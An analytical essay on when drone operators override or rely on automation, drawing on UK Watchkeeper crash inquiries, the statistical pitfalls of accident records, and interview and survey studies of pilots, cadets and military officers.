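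Such a manual could still recommend that operators override the aircraft when its behaviour is probably correct. If commanding a new heading loses 1 point and a collision loses 1,000, the override is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. The pilot's override may have been sensible for this reason, whether or not the turn was correct. But operators who always intervene early will never find out which unexpected manoeuvres would have ended safely, and that information is needed to estimate the manual's probabilities.

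Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, is more worried about overload. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he warned at a conference on 1 December 2026 of "drowning people in the data" once all the sensors and aircraft are connected. Cropsey also said that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators, though he was speaking about operators generally. He wants the decisions left to the pilot to be simple and largely intuitive.

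Keeping an operator's decisions simple may be hard to reconcile with expecting her to judge the software's surprising choices on their merits. To tell a clever route from a faulty one, she needs to know something about the software's reasons and the alternatives, and that information adds to her workload. The problem grows with the number of aircraft, and the Air Force has not made clear how many it expects one person to manage. Trevithick cites past proposals of between three and eight drones per crewed fighter. With eight, a pilot would be flying a fighter while managing more than twice the three aircraft that Porat and colleagues found one operator could control.

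None of these accounts includes an override rate, a trust rating or a workload measurement. More realistic tests may provide some of these data. In September 2026, Trevithick reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the drones were to join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. It would be useful to know how many times operators overrode a drone, how many chances they had to do so, and whether each intervention was right.

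### Cutting the engine during a go-around

Several accident inquiries concern Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone made by Thales that takes off and lands automatically. On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport near Aberporth and veered to the right. According to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, its computer failed to register that it had landed. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the software began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away to try again.

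The aircraft was 40 feet above the ground when the pilot cut the engine. It glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the touchdown point. It came down less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

The Ministry of Defence's report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes a further sentence from it, which states that without any action by the crew the aircraft would have completed its automatic go-around. The crew could then have commanded another approach. (The account in Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) reverses this sentence, so that the drone would have recovered if the crew had taken control.)

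On the report's account, this override was wrong. It was not obviously foolish, because the computer had just failed to register that the aircraft had landed. Cutting the engine might have been reasonable while the aircraft was rolling towards the end of the runway, but at 40 feet it removed the power needed to climb. The pilot had good reason to distrust the software's detection of landings and much less reason to distrust its ability to go around. Lee and See's idea of specificity describes this difference, but a pilot has only seconds to apply it when an aircraft leaves the runway unexpectedly.

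The statement that the go-around would have succeeded is a judgement about something that didn't happen. It is plausible, since another Watchkeeper had climbed away safely after aborting landings in 2015, but those aborts began in the air, while WK050's began on the runway. Outsiders can only partly check the reasoning because the Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some passages when it released the report in response to a freedom-of-information request. One reason was that technical details could harm a contractor's commercial interests.

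### Overriding the aborts and trusting the landing

The 2015 aircraft, WK006, crashed on its third attempt to land at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the crew had no direct control of the flying surfaces and could only send commands to the onboard computer, which flew the aircraft. During a landing, the computer checked a list of conditions, such as the aircraft's height relative to the approach path, and aborted if one went out of limits. The crew could switch off individual checks in advance. They could also select a master override, which made the aircraft continue despite every automatic abort condition, though they could still abort manually.

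On 2 November 2015, fog and low cloud covered the airfield. The pilot and the payload operator, who controls the sensors, had each flown Watchkeeper for fewer than 50 hours outside a simulator and were on their first flight since completing their training. Their captain had flown it live for 92 hours. The captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw the poor weather as a chance for the pilot and payload operator to gain confidence in the system.

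The ground equipment that normally guides a landing had failed, so the aircraft used satellite navigation. It automatically aborted its first two approaches. After discussing the problem with the authorising officer, the crew selected the master override so that the aircraft would not abort the third.

The fault lay in how Watchkeeper's landing software detected a touchdown. Thales expected rough airstrips to damage a wheel switch, so the software inferred contact with the ground from height, acceleration and rotation. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) summarises the inquiry's findings. Low cloud reflected the beams of the laser altimeters, which therefore gave a height of less than a metre. The aircraft was above its approach path and pitched down to rejoin it, and the software registered this movement as a touchdown followed by a bounce.

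Normally, the aircraft would have aborted a few seconds later when it detected no further contact, but it continued because the master override was on. At 325 feet, once the aircraft's vertical acceleration had settled, the computer registered it as on the ground. At 23 feet, the software pushed the nose down, as it would after a real landing to put weight on the nosewheel for steering. The aircraft struck the runway at an angle of 35 degrees. The false reading probably had no effect until 23 feet because the landing software normally moves from the approach to its next stage at about that height (seven metres).

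Of the cases here, WK006 comes closest to the opposite error, leaving faulty automation alone. The crew let the flawed landing logic run, but they did so by overriding the part of the automation that had kept the aircraft safe twice that afternoon. In the terms used for mission plans, their one command was both misuse of the landing software and disuse of its safeguards.

It is harder to fault the crew for not aborting the final approach manually. The altimeters switch on only at the start of the landing phase, which began 62 seconds before the aircraft hit the runway. The crew had at most about a minute to discover that the computer had registered a touchdown in mid-air, and with cloud below 100 feet they could hardly have relied on the view outside. Their earlier decision to use the master override deserves more attention, because Thales had recommended the override for cases in which another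 go-around could put lives at greater risk. The aircraft had taken off with enough fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, so lack of fuel did not force the crew to land. Waiting might not have solved the problem, though, because the cloud could have caused further aborts until it cleared.

A similar accident had happened in October 2014, when WK031 dived into the runway at West Wales Airport from a height of about 10 to 15 feet, according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. Its crew had used the override to land before bad weather arrived, and the software again treated the aircraft as already on the ground. That crew included two experienced former Royal Air Force pilots, according to BBC News' *Aberporth airfield crash drone scrapped, says MoD report*, so inexperience alone does not explain both crashes.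 In both cases, bad weather made an abort look like an obstacle to getting the aircraft home.

The crew of WK006 also had poor information about the automation. Before the flight, they had checked for weather restrictions that would have grounded them. The head of the Defence Safety Authority, Air Marshal Dick Garwood, wrote that Thales's documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, which had probably led operators to expect too much of it. Thales itself had applied cloud limits at West Wales Airport since 2013 without telling the Army operators at Boscombe Down.

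The controls were confusing. The inquiry records as a known problem that two overrides, "ground proximity" and "altitude deviation", were swapped. The crew therefore followed their reference cards and selected "altitude deviation" to stop cloud from triggering a false warning that the aircraft was too close to the ground. After two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017, a later head of the authority, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, criticised Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding the system. According to Janes, he also said they had given its operators "a disproportionate level of complexity".

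A clearer example of failing to override would be an operator who watched an aircraft leave its path, had the time and means to stop it, and did nothing. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 264907* describes a Prion Mk 3 drone that landed short of the runway at Aberporth in 2019 during an autonomous landing. This accident would be an example only if the operator could have seen the shortfall and corrected it in time. Researchers can arrange these conditions in a laboratory experiment, but investigators have to establish them from whatever the aircraft and crew recorded.

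The three Watchkeeper accidents that involved an override all concerned landing software on one type of aircraft, and two of them involved the same fault. They show how a bad override can happen, including with experienced crews, but we can't infer from them how often operators reject good mission plans or accept bad ones.

### Why landing records do not settle the matter

Watchkeeper's records don't allow a comparison of automatic and manual landings, which would be a natural way to judge overrides, because its crews had no means of landing it by hand. When the ground guidance equipment failed, the backup was another automatic landing using a different source of position. Crews could only let the software land the aircraft, change the conditions under which it would abort, or stop the attempt.

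The optionally piloted aircraft could allow a fairer comparison because either a pilot or the software could land it. Some of its test flights established a baseline for human performance. Wang and colleagues report that the software flew better en route, but they give no accident or precision figures comparing its landings with the pilots'.

Even a complete record could mislead if operators took manual control mainly in difficult conditions. The following figures are invented.

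| | Landings in calm weather | Accidents | Landings in strong wind | Accidents | Overall accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 1.9% |
| Manual | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 | 32 (8%) | 6.6% |

Manual landings are as safe as automatic ones in calm weather and safer in strong wind, but their overall accident rate is more than three times as high because most of them happen in strong wind. A fair comparison would match landings for weather, aircraft faults and operator experience, or randomly assign the landing method on flights where either was safe.

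### The overrides that nobody investigates

Accident reports also give a distorted picture because most successful overrides leave nothing to investigate. An operator who cancels a bad approach and then lands safely is unlikely to prompt an inquiry. The UK's Defence Accident Investigation Branch supports formal service inquiries, which follow serious accidents or incidents that cause death, serious injury, major loss of or damage to equipment, or environmental damage. The branch can also examine near misses through non-statutory inquiries, the type used for WK050, which the Defence Safety Authority's *Annual Assurance Report 2023/24* describes as discretionary. The authority convened four inquiries of each type that year across all of UK defence.

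Suppose that operators override the automation in 50 of 1,000 landings, and that 12 of those 50 aircraft would have crashed otherwise. The operators save ten of the 12 but crash three of the 38 that would have landed safely, so overriding reduces the number of crashes among the 50 from 12 to five. Investigators who study only crashes will find the five failed overrides, three of which caused the crash, but not the ten aircraft that operators saved.

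Accident reports can also mislead readers about decisions to leave automation alone. Suppose an operator sees a small deviation on every approach and always lets the software correct it. Her good judgement produces no report, but if the software fails once, her decision to wait may look like complacency because investigators assess it knowing how the flight ended.

Official reports occasionally describe a successful takeover. In December 2020, both engines of a Tekever AR5 drone shut down as it prepared to land at Lydd in Kent, probably because of an onboard data error. The AAIB, the UK's civil air accident investigator, reports that a pilot on the ground, who could see the aircraft, took control and landed it without further incident. But a double engine failure is serious in itself, and there might have been no public report if the pilot had taken over only because an automatic approach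 looked slightly wrong.

Voluntary safety reports can cover less serious events, and they reveal kinds of mistakes that formal inquiries might miss. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), a newsletter from a UK programme that collects safety reports from people in aviation, found recurring human-factors problems with automated flight plans, including plans whose settings did not suit the task. The reports can't show how often these problems occur, because people choose which events to report and nobody counts the flights on which the same settings caused no trouble.

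Routine flight logs could supply the missing cases. Investigators recovered the sequence of landing states from WK006's onboard computer. If other flights leave similar data, a fleet operator could list every landing on which a crew selected an override, whether or not the aircraft was damaged. Reviewers could then judge each decision from what the crew knew at the time. Hiding the outcomes from them would keep a crash or a safe landing from biasing their judgment.

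## What operators say in surveys and interviews

Accident investigators rarely see overrides that end safely, but pilots can describe them. In the interviews for *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley and colleagues asked nine pilots of medium and large drones to describe one event in which they had stepped in unprompted and one in which the system had prompted them to. They excluded events with a bad outcome, such as a crash, so the interviews omit the kind of cases that accident files record. Five of the pilots were serving in the Royal Air Force and four flew for companies. On average they had logged 527 hours on drones of this size.

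Three of the nine unprompted interventions avoided worsening weather, three dealt with faults the system had not yet reported, two corrected a person's wrong entries, and one kept clear of other aircraft. In the weather and traffic cases, the pilots apparently acted on information that the automated flight did not account for, like the operator in the invented mission who heard about the crowd. In the two cases of wrong entries, the automation was presumably following its instructions. An analyst who counted every override in the log as a sign of distrust would probably misjudge these six cases.

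The pilots also described distrust, most often when they knew too little about the automation or could not tell what the aircraft was doing. One said they would not have trusted it at the time "because I don't know what it's doing". Another felt an urge to take control when speed and height holds seemed to do the opposite of what the pilot had asked, until their purpose became clear. A pilot who took control in that situation would be overriding automation that was working properly.

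These findings are based on counts of remarks, so one talkative pilot could strongly influence them. A second researcher who coded part of the transcripts agreed only moderately with the first.

Pilots who distrusted the automation did not always take manual control. One suspected that the aircraft was getting bad data and raised its airspeed as a precaution. Others said they had to keep relying on the automation because they had no means of flying the aircraft by hand, so their continued reliance is very weak evidence that they trusted it.

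### What operators look for before relying on a drone

Parnell and colleagues interviewed six operators in 2022, three from universities, two from industry and one from the military. All were men, with 6 to 400 hours of logged experience. When they discussed trust in a single drone, they most often mentioned their own past experience with it, followed by knowledge of its current state. One had stopped looking at his aircraft in flight "because I know that it's solid". Another said that after a fault he did not trust a drone at all once it was out of sight, because he had no other way to check it.

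His remark fits Gao and Lee's model, in which trust recovers more slowly when people can't see how well the automation is working. The first operator's remark fits the eye-tracking theory that people look less at automation they trust. Neither remark shows that the operator was right about his aircraft.

None of the six had operated a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so their answers about swarms were guesses. They worried about interpreting the group's behaviour. If half the drones suddenly landed, for example, the operator would need to know whether they were avoiding an approaching aircraft or had failed. One operator wanted to know what a failed drone and all the others would do next. But the operators also wanted the software to do most of the managing and to spare them unnecessary information. To satisfy both wishes, a designer would have to predict which information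 an operator will need.

Experiments give some support to the operators' concern about one drone failing. Parnell and colleagues cite evidence of a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable component lowers people's reliance on the whole system. But PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. Experience may therefore help operators trust each drone separately, which Lee and See call specificity. Operators who have never used a swarm may be poor judges of how they would respond to one.

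For *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, Navickienė (2026) interviewed six service members and specialists in Lithuania who had operated drones, which the country's armed forces are still introducing. The interviewees mentioned the weather, the stability of the radio link and video, and the distance to the aircraft. They also wanted to know that a drone would return safely if it lost contact. They disagreed about whether an operator's age affects trust.

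Some operators trusted the equipment because of its manufacturer's name or technical data, and stopped trusting it when it did not perform as advertised. Relying on technical data is reasonable if the data are accurate, but Thales's documents for Watchkeeper were inaccurate.

The Lithuanian operators also said that commanders who tolerate mistakes increase trust. An operator who expects less blame might accept more plans or override more of them. Navickienė did not set out to learn which, since her main questions concerned age, personality and the causes of trust. She concludes that circumstances such as weather and communications account for most of the variation in trust. But six interviews can show only that soldiers mention these circumstances, not how much each one changes their trust.

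Operators in all three sets of interviews tied trust to knowing what the aircraft was doing or what it would do next. The experiments on transparency only partly support this link. People using the more detailed display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment made correct decisions faster, but their trust and the share of wrong plans they rejected did not change significantly. Operators are better able to say what information they would like than whether it would help them catch a mistake.

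### Pilots who have also flown on board

Several pilots in the Southampton interviews compared drones unfavourably with the crewed aircraft they had flown. One pointed out that information from a drone passes through a series of computers before it reaches the display. Some pilots missed the sound of the engine. Some who had flown crewed aircraft did not trust a drone to keep to its plan once a problem arose, and believed they had to intervene.

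Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators online for *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*. One questionnaire measured the operators' general readiness to trust automation, and another measured how trustworthy they considered drone systems. Operators with at least 100 hours of crewed flying rated drones as significantly less trustworthy than those with fewer hours. The two groups did not differ in their general readiness to trust automation.

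Together, these results suggest that the experienced pilots had doubts about drones in particular. But the survey was too small to rule out a difference in general readiness. Even with two equal groups of 19, a difference would have had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The two groups may also have flown different drones, so the lower ratings could reflect worse aircraft.

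Operators who were more willing to trust automation also tended to rate drones as more trustworthy. Part of this link may come from using questionnaires, since people who answer one favourably often answer the next favourably too.

The survey does not show whose trust was better calibrated, because that depends on how reliable the drones were. A pilot with 1,000 hours in a cockpit may know more about what can go wrong, or may expect cues that a drone doesn't need to provide. The interviews contain examples of both. Clare's five participants with military experience also seemed less trusting than the rest. Neither finding shows whether sceptical operators catch more bad plans or just reject more good ones.

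### Cadets, officers and higher stakes

Surveys of future and senior officers cover AI more often than drones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the survey experiment that comes closest to a decision about a proposed plan. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point each classified ten pictured aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Kahn and colleagues described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

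| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust in AI (0–1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – adviser described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The summary statistics in the same paper give rates of changing answers about twice as high, 14 and 23 per cent, so the contrast between the groups is more certain than the rates themselves.)

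The two groups gave almost the same average trust score, but the cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often as the other group. A survey that asked only about trust would not have shown this difference. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated and less prone to over-rely on automation, possibly because of their training. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the public had less reason to defend their first answer, since they scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. The cadets were better at the task and had more reason to keep their first answer, as Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence would predict.

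The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is also weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. They sensibly gave more weight to an adviser they believed was well tested, but Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was correct, so that adviser should have been wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to the adviser's description, not its accuracy, and an operator who accepts plans because of a planner's reputation could do the same. The three-year gap between the surveys is another difficulty, because AI tools became much more familiar in that time.

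Senior officers say their trust depends on what the AI is for. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI used in a fictional war and rated their trust in the AI. The descriptions differed at random in nine features, including the AI's purpose, its precision and how much control people kept.

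On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.07 higher when the AI collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes. It was 0.11 higher when the AI was most precise than when it was moderately precise. On the five-point scale the officers used, these differences are roughly a quarter of a point and just under half a point. The officers also trusted AI more when it was not fully autonomous and when international rules governed it. An earlier study that Lushenko reviews found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire.

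These answers agree with Kohn and colleagues' finding that people tend to rely more on themselves when more is at stake. On a real mission, however, high stakes often come with a high workload, which can lead operators to rely more on the automation. An officer reading a description doesn't have that workload. Lushenko's descriptions also included results, such as the number of civilian casualties, which an operator doesn't know when she accepts a plan.

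*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop", which usually means supervising the system and stepping in when necessary. This is close to management by exception, whereas the airline pilots in the earlier survey generally preferred management by consent. The difference may come from their roles, since staff officers are considering a policy while pilots are thinking about their own next decision.

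Officers may support human supervision because they assume that the supervisor will notice mistakes. But supervision may not be enough, since participants in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment left more wrong labels in place when they had only a veto than in any other condition.

### Mistakes that nobody remembers

A pilot can describe a plan she rejected, but not a bad plan she accepted without noticing the fault. If the plan did no visible harm, she will remember it as a good one. Interviews therefore reveal overrides and needless distrust better than they reveal misuse, such as accepting a faulty plan, and interviewing more pilots would not fix this. An operator may truthfully say that she checks every route and still miss a fault, such as a route that crosses a village.

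Kahn and colleagues knew the right answer for each aircraft, so their method does not rely on memory. Researchers could similarly show drone operators real routes, including a few faulty ones, and ask whether they would accept, edit or reject each one. None of the surveys described here did this.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets and offered a little course credit, and 45 per cent completed the survey. Suppose 60 per cent of those who answered had said they would overrule an AI that contradicted them. The share among all the cadets could then be anywhere from 27 to 82 per cent, depending on what the other 293 would have said. The true figure would probably be nearer the middle, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

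Recruitment through personal contacts makes the bias harder to estimate. Parnell and colleagues found their operators through a research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, and some of Navickienė's participants recommended others. Both methods may favour people already interested in the subject or people who think alike.

Volunteers also choose when to answer, usually at a quiet moment. One drone pilot in the Southampton interviews described being on duty at a low point in the body's daily rhythm, when "you're maybe not fully paying attention". The same pilot might sincerely report checking everything when filling in a questionnaire after a night's sleep.
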